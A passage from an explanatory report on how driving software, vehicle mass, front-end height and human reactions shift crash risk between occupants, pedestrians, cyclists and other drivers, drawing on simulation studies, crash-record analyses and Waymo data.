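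The scenarios also covered a narrow range of situations. Of the 683, 547 came from a single type of T-junction with one road layout, 71 involved merging, and 65 used recorded traffic from an American motorway. Tolksdorf and colleagues use a cyclist to explain their idea, but the scenarios they describe involve other vehicles. The simulations therefore provide evidence about moving risk between the car and other vehicles, but little about pedestrians or cyclists. The severity measure also made harm to the two parties more similar than it would be in a real collision, and the researchers expect a better measure to show greater differences in risk.

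### Equality and worst-case terms

In a 2023 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Geisslinger and colleagues added two terms to the average risk. The equality term is the average difference in risk across all pairs of road users. The worst-case term is the greatest harm anyone could suffer on a path, however unlikely.

They tested 2,000 scenarios in cities, on country roads and on motorways in the United States, Europe and China. Some were recorded from real traffic and others were designed to be dangerous. All the terms had equal weight. The researchers concluded that pedestrians and cyclists gained more than the car lost, compared with the selfish planner. They showed this mostly in charts of the highest risks and did not give a percentage for each group.

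The equality term can favour making someone less safe without making anyone safer. On the middle path in the lorry example, the occupant's risk is 60 and the cyclist's is 40. Suppose a second path puts both at 60. With equal weights, the middle path scores 70, which is the average risk of 50 plus the difference of 20 between the two people. The second path scores 60, because the average is 60 and the difference is zero. The lower score favours the second path, even though it is more dangerous for the cyclist and no safer for the occupant.

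This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If the average and equality terms have equal weight, raising the safest person's risk always reduces the sum of the two terms until that person is no longer the safest. Since the safest person is often inside the car, the planner might also expose its own occupants to pointless danger. Giving the equality term less than half the weight of the average would prevent this.

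The worst-case term can also conflict with the average. Suppose one path has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm of 0.9 to a pedestrian, and another has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing harm of 0.5 to a driver. The first path has far less expected harm, but the worst-case term favours the second because its worst outcome is less severe. The term therefore tends to protect pedestrians and cyclists, who suffer the most in a collision, but to increase injuries overall. Because the term ignores how unlikely the worst outcome usually is, Geisslinger and colleagues include an exponent that can reduce its influence.

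Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised this combination of principles in a published response, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo argued that the planner took some of its principles out of context and that the principles could directly oppose one another. The two conflicts above support the second objection.

Tolksdorf and colleagues add that the planner calculates risk only from the car's point of view and leaves out differences between the two parties in both severity and uncertainty. They are right about uncertainty, but the planner's harm equation does account for differences in severity, since it assigns the lighter party a larger change of speed. When the paper on the planner appeared, the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023) said that the researchers had tested the software only in simulation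 and would later try it on a research vehicle.

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) gives more detailed figures. Its software learned to drive by trial and error in 1,300 simulated scenarios based on real American traffic. It received rewards for progress and smooth driving but had to keep accumulated risk within a limit. One version counted only the car's own risk, while the other counted everyone's average risk and added the equality and worst-case terms. The researchers then tested both versions in 75 scenarios not used in training. The table gives the average risk scores, which combine the probability of a collision with its severity. A lower limit is stricter.

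| Limit on risk cost | Car's risk, own-risk version | Car's risk, everyone's-risk version | Others' risk, own-risk version | Others' risk, everyone's-risk version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.099 | 0.071 |
| 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.031 | 0.157 | 0.088 |
| 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.119 | 0.099 |

At the two stricter limits, the version that counted everyone's risk was safer than the own-risk version for both the car and others. At the loosest limit, it shifted risk to the occupants, with the car's risk about a quarter higher and other people's about a sixth lower. Both versions did better than software with no risk cost, which scored 0.082 for the car and 0.398 for others. The scores varied widely; others' average risk of 0.071, for example, had a spread of 0.074.

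Including other people's risk in the training did not always protect them. Li and Okhrin also tested a simpler design with no memory of past events. At the strictest limit, others' risk was 0.213 when the training included everyone's risk and 0.158 when it included only the car's. Li and Okhrin attribute such reversals to ineffective training.

"Others" in these results combines people in vehicles with pedestrians and cyclists, so a lower average could hide a higher risk to cyclists. Li and Okhrin describe one scenario with a cyclist, on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic. Their full design, trained on everyone's risk, stayed behind the cyclist, while the weaker designs tried to overtake. All the designs used the same reward system, which deducted 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and 10 for hitting a vehicle.

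Their risk formula is also poorly suited to comparing lane positions, because it gives a collision zero probability unless the outlines of the two road users overlap on their predicted paths. If a car was predicted to pass 20 centimetres from a cyclist, the formula would assign the cyclist no risk, although a small wobble could be fatal. In the lorry example, it could give all three overtaking paths a risk of zero.

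### When the harm estimate is wrong

A harm estimate that is accurate on average for a group can still be wrong for most people in it. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately leave age and sex out of their harm estimates, to comply with the law in many countries and the recommendations of ethics committees. But people differ in how well their bodies withstand a crash. Goodall cites estimates that a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old and that women are 28% more likely to die than men.

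Suppose the threefold difference also applies to pedestrians, and that a car travelling at a certain speed would kill 5% of the 20-year-olds it hit and 15% of the 70-year-olds. The software uses 10% for everyone. It has to choose between a path with a 10-in-a-million chance of hitting a 70-year-old and one with a 15-in-a-million chance of hitting a 20-year-old. It estimates 1 expected death per million on the path near the 70-year-old and 1.5 on the other, so it takes the first. The true figures are 1.5 and 0.75, so its choice doubles the expected deaths compared with the other path and puts the danger on the frailer person, even though it counts every death equally.

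The same equation barely distinguishes children from adults, because it separates them only by mass, and both are very light compared with a car. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a stationary 20 kg child, the child's speed changes by about 49 km/h, compared with 48 km/h for a 75 kg adult. The equation leaves out any other difference in how a child's body is struck or how well it recovers.

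Geisslinger and colleagues found that their crash records would have biased the planner against front-seat passengers. This is probably because many cars have nobody in that seat, so collisions on that side look less harmful in the records than they would be if a passenger were sitting there. To correct the bias, they made the harm values symmetrical for the two sides of the car.

More accurate estimates would reduce total deaths, but they would also shift risk towards people who are more likely to survive. Goodall gives the example of a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. If the car minimises harm, it will always hit the one with the helmet. Including age in the estimates would similarly direct cars towards young adults.

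A designer could instead use the frailest pedestrian's risk of death for every pedestrian. In the two-pedestrian example, the software would use 15% for both and still choose the path near the 70-year-old. But it would be more careful around both whenever it could protect them by slowing down or accepting more risk to the car, and it would not need to estimate anyone's age.

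## How vehicle weight and front-end design move risk from occupants to others

Software can change how likely a collision is and whom it involves, but the harm also depends on the vehicle's weight and the shape of its front, which manufacturers settle years before any software chooses a path. The evidence on these design features is far better than the evidence on driving software, because crashes involving heavy and tall vehicles with human drivers go back decades.

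### How two vehicles share a crash

Suppose two vehicles with masses m₁ and m₂ meet head-on at velocities v₁ and v₂, crumple together and move on as one. Their total momentum, which is mass times velocity, stays the same, so their common velocity V after the crash satisfies

m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ = (m₁ + m₂)V

The first vehicle's change in speed is the difference between V and v₁, which works out as

Δv₁ = m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) × closing speed

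When two vehicles collide, each one's change in speed is the other's share of their combined mass multiplied by the closing speed, which is the speed at which they approach each other. At a closing speed of 90 km/h, a 2,500 kg car changes speed by 30 km/h and a 1,250 kg car by 60 km/h. The two changes always add up to the closing speed, so extra weight in one car reduces its driver's change in speed and increases the other driver's by the same amount.

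Making one car heavier can raise the two drivers' combined risk of death in a collision, because each driver's risk rises much faster than the change in their car's speed. A rule of thumb in crash research is that risk is proportional to the fourth power of that change. When two 1,250 kg cars collide head-on at a closing speed of 90 km/h, each changes speed by 45 km/h. Call each driver's risk in that crash 1. If one driver switches to a 2,500 kg car, that car changes speed by 30 km/h and the other by 60 km/h. The first driver's risk falls to 0.2 and the other driver's rises to 3.2, so the total rises from 2 to 3.4.

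If the second driver also buys a 2,500 kg car, both return to a risk of 1 and are only as safe as they were in the lighter cars, even though each was better off in the heavier car whatever the other drove. This calculation covers only mass. A longer front also gives a vehicle more room to crumple, which can protect its occupants without harming anyone else.

### What crash records show about weight

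Li (2012) and Anderson and Auffhammer (2014) used vehicle identification numbers to match American police crash reports to vehicle weights. Both studies found that an extra 100 kg of vehicle weight raised the probability of a death in the struck vehicle by 10%. Van Ommeren and colleagues (2013) found a 14% increase in Dutch data. Compounded over 1,250 kg, the American estimate would multiply the risk by 3.3, close to the 3.2 from the fourth-power rule. However, few of the American crashes studied can have involved so large a weight difference.

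These studies have to separate the effect of heavy vehicles from the effect of the people who drive them. Comparing only vehicles that crashed removes the effect of differences in how often people crash. Counting deaths in the other vehicle also helps, because drivers don't choose the weight of the vehicle that hits them. Neither step fully controls for how the heavy vehicle's driver behaved, so if owners of heavy vehicles tend to drive faster, speed accounts for part of the 10%.

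White (2004), in *The "Arms Race" on American Roads*, measured how much light trucks, which in American usage include pickups and sport utility vehicles (SUVs), protect their occupants and endanger others. She estimated that for every million light trucks that replace cars, between 34 and 93 more car occupants, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists die each year. According to The Economist's *Americans’ Love Affair with Big Cars Is Killing Them* (2024), her estimates imply 4.3 additional fatal crashes among other people for each one that the larger vehicle's occupants avoid. White's earlier working paper estimated 3,700 additional fatal crashes a year and 1,400 avoided, a ratio of about 2.6 to 1. The ratio depends on the method, but total fatal crashes rise in both versions.

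An authority minimising total expected deaths would therefore have rejected the switch from cars to light trucks. The switch happened because buyers were not trying to minimise total deaths. In the working paper, White argues that no traffic law or institution made drivers of heavy vehicles take account of the danger to others.

Vehicles have changed since then. In *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* (2025), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, examined crashes between two vehicles that were each one to four years old. The table gives the change in annual driver deaths per million registered vehicles for each additional 500 pounds (227 kg) of vehicle weight. The average vehicle in the study weighed 4,000 pounds.

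| Vehicle gaining 500 pounds | Its own drivers | Drivers of cars it crashes with |
|---|---|---|
| Car under 4,000 pounds | 17 fewer | Less than 1 more |
| SUV under 4,000 pounds | 13 fewer | 1 more |
| Pickup under 4,000 pounds | Less than 1 fewer | 4 more |
| Car over 4,000 pounds | 2 more | 2 more |
| SUV over 4,000 pounds | Less than 1 more | 2 more |
| Pickup over 4,000 pounds | Less than 1 fewer | 7 more |

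Adding weight to a light SUV prevents 13 deaths among its occupants and causes one more among other people. This shifts risk to others but lowers total deaths, so someone minimising the total would accept it, at least on these figures. Adding weight to a heavy pickup causes about seven more deaths in other cars and prevents less than one in the pickup.

The momentum formula helps explain why extra weight eventually stops benefiting occupants. In a crash with a 4,000-pound vehicle at a closing speed of 100 km/h, increasing the weight of the driver's own vehicle from 3,000 to 3,500 pounds cuts the driver's change in speed from 57 km/h to 53, while increasing it from 6,000 to 6,500 cuts the change from 40 to 38. Under the fourth-power rule, the second increase removes less than a fifth as much risk as the first. IIHS adds that better airbags and other protection have reduced the advantage of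 a larger vehicle, and that a heavier-than-average vehicle is more likely to crash into something lighter than itself.

Restricting the study to recent vehicles made their equipment more comparable, but rates per registered vehicle still depend on who drives a vehicle, how far and how fast. For example, the two additional deaths among drivers of heavy cars probably reflect who buys such cars, or chance, because extra mass cannot by itself make a head-on crash worse for the person in the heavier car. The figures also leave out passengers and pedestrians.

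IIHS found that changing the front-end design of SUVs and pickups greatly reduced the danger to people in cars that collided with them. The front structures of older SUVs and pickups sat too high to meet a car's crumple zone and rode up over its bonnet. From 2009, manufacturers voluntarily aligned these structures with those of cars. In 2011–16, when some vehicles in the study still had the old design, car occupants were 90% more likely to die in a crash with an SUV weighing over 5,000 pounds than in one with another car. In 2017–22, the figure was 20%. In crashes with pickups, their risk of death fell from two and a half times that in a crash with another car to a little under twice.

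Part of the improvement came from stronger cars with side airbags, and some came from changes in vehicle weight. The share of recent SUVs weighing more than 5,000 pounds fell from nearly 11% to 7.4%, although the share of pickups over 4,000 pounds rose from 91% to 97%. IIHS still credits much of the gain to the redesign, which did not require SUV occupants to give up protection.

### Tall fronts and people on foot

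The shape of a vehicle's front matters more to a pedestrian than its weight, which makes little direct difference because any car is so much heavier than a person. In an impact at 50 km/h, doubling a car's weight from 1,250 kg to 2,500 kg raises a 75 kg pedestrian's change in speed only from 47 to 49 km/h.

A low, sloping front strikes an adult's legs and usually carries the person onto the bonnet. A tall, blunt front strikes an adult's pelvis or a child's chest, and is more likely to throw the person forward into the road. The Conversation's *Big cars might make you feel safer but here's how vehicle size impacts others in a crash* reports computer simulations in which an SUV exerted twice as much force on a pedestrian's brain as a saloon car at the same speed. In other simulations, pedestrians hit the ground faster when struck by vehicles with high fronts.

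In *Do sports utility vehicles (SUVs) and light truck vehicles (LTVs) cause more severe injuries ...?*, Robinson, Edwards and colleagues (2025) combined 24 studies of real crashes, covering 682,509 pedestrian and cyclist casualties between the late 1980s and 2022. The table shows how much higher the odds of each outcome were when the striking vehicle was an SUV or other light truck instead of a car, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

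| Outcome | Adults and all-age samples | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury, rather than slight injury | 24% (15–34%) | 28% (19–37%) |
| Death, rather than any injury | 44% (33–56%) | 82% (57–111%) |

About 3% of the casualties in these studies died. If cars hit 1,000 adults and 30 died, SUVs hitting the same people would kill about 43. In two large American datasets, the odds of death for children under ten (the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving) were 130% higher when they were hit by an SUV rather than a car.

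Most of these comparisons used raw counts. If SUV owners do more of their driving on fast roads, raw counts will make the vehicles themselves look more dangerous than they are. Robinson and colleagues therefore looked at ten comparisons that had both raw results and results adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the location and the weather. Adjustment changed the results only modestly, and the changes made SUVs look more dangerous. They excluded studies that adjusted for vehicle weight, because weight may be one reason SUVs do more harm.

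Most of the evidence was American (44 of 55 comparisons), but the pattern seems to hold elsewhere. In a British study, Goodman, Edwards and Laverty (2025) analysed 359,003 pedestrians and cyclists hurt in collisions with a single car or SUV. *Effect of vehicle size on pedestrian and cyclist fatalities* (Flint, 2025), a note for emergency doctors, quotes their conclusion that SUVs cause more severe injuries, "with the strongest effect in children".

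"SUV" has no international legal definition, so measurements of the front itself are more useful to a designer. Robinson and colleagues cite the economist Justin Tyndall, who matched American crash records to vehicle dimensions. He estimated that each additional 10 cm of front-end height raised a pedestrian's odds of death by 22% overall, 21% for adults and 81% for children. In a Belgian study, the increase was 27% per 10 cm for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists together. Robinson and colleagues also cite American research in which tall fronts, whether sloped or blunt, raised a pedestrian's odds of death by about 45% compared with low, sloping ones. Medium-height blunt fronts raised them by 26%.

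All these figures describe what happens once a vehicle has hit someone. They don't show how often that happens, and a high bonnet could make it more likely by hiding a child from the driver. Robinson and colleagues found little evidence on whether it does. Three American studies of whole areas linked more light trucks to more injuries among pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, while a New Zealand study found that deaths and serious injuries among all road users occurred at similar rates for SUVs and other cars.

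To estimate the effect on total deaths, Robinson and colleagues combined the increase in the odds with the share of car crashes that involve an SUV. If P is that share and OR is the odds ratio, the proportion of deaths that would not have happened with ordinary cars is

P(OR − 1) / (1 + P(OR − 1))

With P at 45% and OR at 1.44, the result for the United States is 17% of adult pedestrian and cyclist deaths in crashes with cars or SUVs, or about 620 people a year. For children it is 27%, or about 60 a year. For Europe, where the researchers assumed P was 20%, the results are about 8% for adults and 14% for children. The Conversation cites a lower US estimate of about 460 deaths in 2019, which covers only pedestrians.

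Neither estimate includes how replacing every SUV would affect the people inside them. But a manufacturer can lower or soften the front of a vehicle without making the vehicle lighter, so pedestrians could get much of the benefit without occupants becoming less safe.

### The bull bar

A bull bar is a rigid metal frame on the front of a vehicle, designed to protect it in a collision with a large animal. In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019) argue that regulators have already faced the kind of choice that driving software involves when dealing with bull bars.

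Bonnefon and colleagues begin with a car whose only ethical instruction is to avoid crashes, which gives it no basis for choosing when every path is likely to hurt somebody. Such moments may be rare, but a fleet goes through ordinary traffic situations millions of times, so small differences in how the cars drive will affect the ratio of passenger to pedestrian deaths. A bull bar also changes this ratio. The owner who fits one doesn't select a victim, and it may be impossible to prove that the bar caused any particular death, but more pedestrians die overall. Regulators restricted bull bars because of that overall effect. In Europe, for example, Directive 2005/66/EC required the bars to pass impact tests using models of a pedestrian's head and legs. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that if it is proper to regulate a metal part because it changes the ratio, it is also proper to regulate software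 that does so.

A bull bar is a good analogy for a fixed setting such as Uber's decision to disable emergency braking in its test cars. Both are in place before the car meets anyone, and both favour the people in the car over pedestrians who had no say in the matter.

But a change in the ratio of occupant to pedestrian deaths is a poor reason to regulate anything. Suppose 40 occupants and 20 pedestrians die each year in a town, a ratio of 2 to 1. If bull bars changed the figures to 39 and 24, the ratio would fall to about 1.6. If seat belts instead changed them to 28 and 20, assuming belted drivers took no more risks than before, the ratio would fall further, to 1.4, yet governments require seat belts. The objection to bull bars is that they cause four more pedestrian deaths. In this example total deaths also rise, from 60 to 63, so even someone who cared only about the total would ban them.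 Software that saved ten occupants for every additional pedestrian death would be a harder case, which the bull bar precedent does not settle.

Software can change the probability of a crash as well as its severity, whereas a bull bar makes a crash worse but leaves its probability almost unchanged. Software can therefore make crashes less likely for everybody while still favouring occupants in the crashes that happen, so a regulator would need to know each group's risk as well as how the groups compare.

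Braking settings are also harder to test than bull bars. An inspector can fire a model head at a bull bar and measure the result in an afternoon, but the effect of a braking setting depends on traffic, weather and what other people do. At the American average of about one pedestrian death per 510 million miles, a company might replace the software several times before it had enough crash data to measure the effect. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), by an expert group that Bonnefon chaired for the European Commission, recommended that no category of road user should face more risk than under conventional driving. It applied this to each new model or update, so an average improvement across a maker's whole fleet would not be enough.

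It is also easier to predict whom a bull bar will hurt than whom a driving system will hurt. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a hypothetical driving system that reduces total deaths but kills more emergency workers at roadside crash scenes. A regulator could find that problem only if it thought to test for it.

### What crash ratings reward

Car buyers often consult crash ratings, but if a rating is based only on injuries to occupants, a manufacturer can't improve it by protecting anyone else. In NHTSA's frontal test, a vehicle hits a rigid wall at 56 km/h. The wall doesn't move, so the vehicle's speed changes by roughly 56 km/h whatever it weighs. Extra weight therefore brings no direct advantage, and the test measures how well the body and restraints protect the people inside.

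It can still encourage designs that are dangerous to others. The average force needed to stop a vehicle of mass m from speed v over a crush distance d is

F = mv² / 2d

If two cars hit a wall at the same speed and both crumple by 60 cm, stopping a 1,250 kg car takes an average force of about 250 kilonewtons, and stopping a 2,500 kg car takes about 500. The heavier car therefore needs a front twice as stiff to stop as gently as the lighter one. When the two cars collide with each other, each pushes on the other with equal force, so the weaker front gives way first. Both cars could earn the same rating in the wall test, but the lighter car's occupants would be at a disadvantage in this collision because their car is both lighter and less stiff.

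Safety ratings can account for the risk a car poses to others. Since 2020 Euro NCAP, the European rating programme, has crashed cars into a moving trolley with a crushable face and deducted points from those that damage the trolley too much. It has also included pedestrian protection tests in its overall star rating since 2009. NHTSA's stars cover frontal crashes, side crashes and rollovers, and consider only the risk to the car's own occupants. In late 2024 the agency decided to add a pedestrian-impact test to its consumer information, reported separately from the stars.

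European law has required new car models to pass pedestrian-impact tests since 2005, and Robinson and colleagues describe American standards for protecting pedestrians as weaker. In September 2024, NHTSA proposed a head-protection standard that would also apply to pickups and large SUVs. It estimated that this would save 67 lives a year, about 1% of annual pedestrian deaths. That is far below the estimates for replacing SUVs with cars, partly because softer bonnets would still be just as high.

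Consumer demand is unlikely to close the gap in risk between occupants and others. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff surveyed people about automated cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a greater number of others. Participants approved of such cars and wanted other people to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers at all costs. They also disapproved of regulations requiring this sacrifice. Buyers of heavy cars face a similar choice between their own safety and other people's, though they may not think of it that way.

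### Vehicles that carry nobody

A delivery vehicle that never carries people adds no occupant deaths to the expected total, so its designer can remove the seats, the airbags and much of the weight. In 2020 NHTSA allowed the company Nuro to operate a small delivery vehicle without mirrors or a conventional glass windscreen, since there would be no driver to use them.

Lower vehicle weight would mainly help people in other vehicles. If a 2,500 kg van hits a 1,250 kg car at a closing speed of 90 km/h, the car changes speed by 60 km/h. If a 500 kg delivery vehicle hits it instead, the car changes speed by 26 km/h, and the car driver's risk falls to about a thirtieth under the fourth-power rule. A pedestrian benefits much less. In an impact at 50 km/h, the lighter vehicle reduces the pedestrian's change in speed only from 49 km/h to 43 km/h, so a soft front and a lower speed would help more.

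Some conflicts remain even when a vehicle has no occupants. In the earlier example of a car between a lorry and a cyclist, waiting behind the cyclist had the lowest total, at 50 expected deaths per billion encounters. Without an occupant, the total is 30 for waiting, which still endangers the cyclist and the driver behind, and 20 for overtaking close to the lorry. An empty vehicle that minimised expected deaths would therefore overtake, doubling the risk to the cyclist compared with waiting.

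Other cars may not be able to take advantage of an unoccupied vehicle either. BBC Science Focus' *Could your self-driving car choose to kill you?* points out that automated cars will not know whether other vehicles are carrying passengers. A car that assumed a delivery vehicle was occupied might swerve towards a cyclist to avoid hitting it, even if it held only groceries. The delivery vehicle could broadcast that it had no one on board, but other cars would need to trust the signal.

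A driverless taxi between fares is also empty, but it keeps the weight and stiff structure that protect its passengers on other trips. Its software can still treat empty and occupied trips differently. With nobody on board, the taxi could brake hard for anything that might be a person, endangering only the people in the vehicles behind.

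## How other people's reactions and extra travel move risk

When a car brakes hard, the danger to the people behind depends partly on how they drive. A forecast of total deaths can miss such dangers if it assumes that everyone else will keep behaving and travelling as they do now. Drivers and pedestrians may respond to automated cars in ways that endanger themselves or others, and more convenient travel can put more traffic on the road. Either change can raise a group's risk above its baseline, even if the designers correctly estimated every risk under the earlier traffic conditions.

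### Drivers behind a braking car

Suppose two cars are travelling at 54 km/h, or 15 metres per second, with a 15-metre gap between them. When the car in front brakes, the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then makes an emergency stop, slowing by 7.5 metres per second every second. The car behind needs 37.5 metres to stop, including the distance it travels while the driver reacts. If the car in front brakes half as hard, it stops in 30 metres, and the car behind stops with 7.5 metres to spare. If the car in front also makes an emergency stop, it stops in 15 metres, and the car behind hits it at about 38 km/h.

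In general, the driver behind can avoid a crash only if the gap is at least

vt + v²/2b − v²/2a

where v is the speed of both cars, t is the reaction time, b is how hard the car behind brakes and a is how hard the car in front brakes. The harder the car in front brakes, the larger the gap has to be. Drivers who can see a pedestrian step out may start braking before the car ahead does. They get no such warning if the automated car brakes for something they can't see, or for a plastic bag that its software has mistaken for a person. A false alarm endangers the people behind without protecting anybody in front.

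In the 38 km/h crash, two cars of equal weight would each change speed by about 19 km/h, which people wearing seat belts usually survive. A motorcyclist has much less protection, and one died in Tempe, Arizona, after hitting the back of a Waymo car.

Police and insurers usually blame the driver behind, so counting only at-fault crashes can hide this shift. Suppose that over a certain distance, human drivers run into the vehicle ahead ten times, and other drivers run into them ten times. Over the same distance, automated cars brake earlier and harder, so they hit the vehicle ahead twice, but other drivers hit them 20 times. At-fault crashes fall from ten to two, while total rear-end crashes rise from 20 to 22.

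The car in front can also be largely responsible for a rear-end crash. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined 53 rear-end crashes that involved automated cars and that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. The automated car ran into another vehicle in only three of these crashes, but the researchers judged it the likely or possible main contributor in seven.

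Operators' descriptions of crashes can further bias counts of which vehicle struck the other. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to code the crash narratives that operators file with NHTSA. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. Based on the operators' wording, the model classified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only seven of them.

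### What the rear-end records show

The study by Teoh and colleagues is the best recent comparison because it distinguishes the striking vehicle from the struck one in rear-end crashes. It covers about 50 million miles that Waymo cars drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The human comparison uses police-reported crashes in the same areas, excluding motorways. The table covers two-vehicle rear-end crashes, and the expected number is how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

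| Who hit whom | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead | 2 | 22 | −91% (−98% to −63%) |
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind | 13 | 22 | −40% (−65% to +3%) |

On these figures, people in front of a Waymo car gained a great deal and people behind it gained less, but both gained, so risk did not shift from one group to the other. But the second row is based on 13 crashes, and its interval just includes no change. The researchers also had to judge from short narratives which crashes a human driver would have reported.

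Waymo's effect on crash rates may differ between cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, 2025), a Waymo study covering 56.7 million miles, found no statistically significant increase in any of 11 crash types. In Phoenix, however, other drivers rear-ended Waymo cars slightly more often than expected, according to ScienceBlog.

Jang's comparison covers every American operator but has no mileage figures, so it can only compare one kind of crash with another. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind, whereas for human drivers the two happened equally often. Jang notes that abrupt braking could produce a low ratio by making other drivers hit automated cars more often. He sees no sign of this, because automated cars were stationary in 52% of their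 rear-end crashes, against 65% for human-driven cars. This is weak reassurance, since a car still braking when hit counts as moving.

Waymo publishes counts of injury crashes, regardless of fault, covering 271 million miles up to June 2026. It reports 88 rear-end crashes with an injury, 48% fewer than the expected 169. The count doesn't show whether the people hurt were in the Waymo car or the other vehicle, or which vehicle hit the other.

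Empty cars also make the benefit to other people look larger in the injury figures than it is. Nearly half the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied (31 of 64) had nobody inside. If a driver runs into the back of an empty car, only the people in the driver's own car can be hurt. The number of injury crashes could therefore fall just because the car in front was empty, without anyone else being safer.

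Airbags are a better guide to harm in the other vehicle, because a front airbag can deploy in a car that hits something whether or not the car in front is occupied. Waymo reports 34 rear-end crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, 41% fewer than the expected 57. It gives separate rates for airbags in its own cars only for all crash types combined. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo car were 95% rarer than with human drivers. Subtracting these from the total leaves crashes in which airbags deployed only in other vehicles. Their rate was 0.24 per million miles, 56% lower than the 0.55 for human drivers. People in other vehicles seem to have benefited, but less than Waymo's passengers.

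None of these counts would include a crash in which a Waymo car braked suddenly, the car behind stopped in time and a third car hit the second. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, to match police records of human drivers, which also leave out untouched vehicles. But if automated cars trigger more of these crashes than human drivers do, the comparison would not show the difference.

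### Safer cars and riskier drivers

People may also respond to safety equipment in their own cars. From the mid-1960s, American regulators required new cars to have seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns and other protective equipment. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without it. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the rules had not reduced deaths, because better-protected drivers took more risks.

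Peltzman fitted an equation to American death rates from 1947 to 1965, using factors such as income, speed, alcohol and the number of young drivers. He then used it to predict what death rates after 1965 would have been without the rules. Total deaths were close to the prediction, but fewer occupants and more pedestrians died than predicted. His comparison of states did not show the same shift, so the claim about pedestrians depended on the national trend.

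Suppose 80 occupants and 20 pedestrians die each year, and new equipment makes a crash 20% less likely to kill an occupant. If nobody drives differently, 64 occupants and 20 pedestrians die. If drivers take less care and crashes of every kind rise by 10%, about 70 occupants and 22 pedestrians die. Total deaths still fall, to about 92, but some risk has shifted onto pedestrians. If crashes rise by 19%, the total returns to about 100, with 76 deaths among occupants and 24 among pedestrians. Peltzman's national figures resembled this last case.

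Later studies mostly found a smaller effect. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and Offsetting Behavior*, used a longer run of national data and found some sign of riskier driving, but a much larger benefit to occupants. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, compared seat-belt use and deaths across American states. They found that belts reduced total deaths, though by less than NHTSA had assumed, and no significant evidence that belted drivers put others in more danger. Their test is stronger than Peltzman's because states introduced belt laws at different times, whereas a national trend can change for many reasons at once.

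Some evidence supports Peltzman. Peterson, Hoffer and Millner (1995), in *Are Drivers of Air-Bag-Equipped Cars More Aggressive?*, concluded from insurance and police data that drivers with airbags drove more aggressively and increased the danger to others. But this may be because aggressive drivers were more likely to buy cars with airbags. Overall, the studies make it unlikely that riskier driving cancels out the whole safety gain, but even a partial offset can leave pedestrians at greater risk while total deaths fall.

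A passenger in a fully automated car can't respond to better protection by driving faster, but the company that sets the car's speed can make it drive faster or use better sensors to justify passing closer to cyclists. People outside the car can also change how they behave.

### How people behave around automated cars

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to predict that pedestrians would cross more freely in front of automated cars because they would have little fear of being hit. Even if the cars always stopped, the danger could move to drivers behind them. Pedestrians who got used to stepping out could also be in more danger from human drivers on the same street.

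Small field experiments give only limited support for such predictions. In *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher and colleagues disguised a driver as a car seat and recorded 67 people who met the apparently driverless car at a crossing or roundabout. Pedestrians generally dealt with the car smoothly, except when it moved into the crossing just as they were about to use it. But these were first encounters, so the experiment didn't test how people behave once they have learned that such cars give way.

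Drivers may respond more. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) reports a small test in the Netherlands with a car that participants believed was automated. Drivers pulled out into smaller gaps in front of it than in front of an ordinary car, and left less room after overtaking it. They came closest when the researchers had told them good things about the car's behaviour. A reputation for caution could therefore lead other drivers to take risks that offset some of the safety benefit.

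Jang's crash data show that human drivers also run into automated cars that have stopped. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, 65% of the automated cars were stationary at impact, compared with 6% of human-driven cars in the same position. When one vehicle turned into another's path, the figures were 42% and 5%. Automated cars may be stopping where other drivers don't expect it, which would shift risk to those drivers. Or they may be stopping to avoid a crash that a human driver would have had while moving, which would make the crash milder for everyone. The crash types alone can't show which is more common.

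### More miles at a lower rate

Suppose automated cars cut deaths per mile by 20%, but people find them so convenient that total mileage rises by 40%. Total deaths would then be 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12 times what they were, so 100 deaths a year would become 112.

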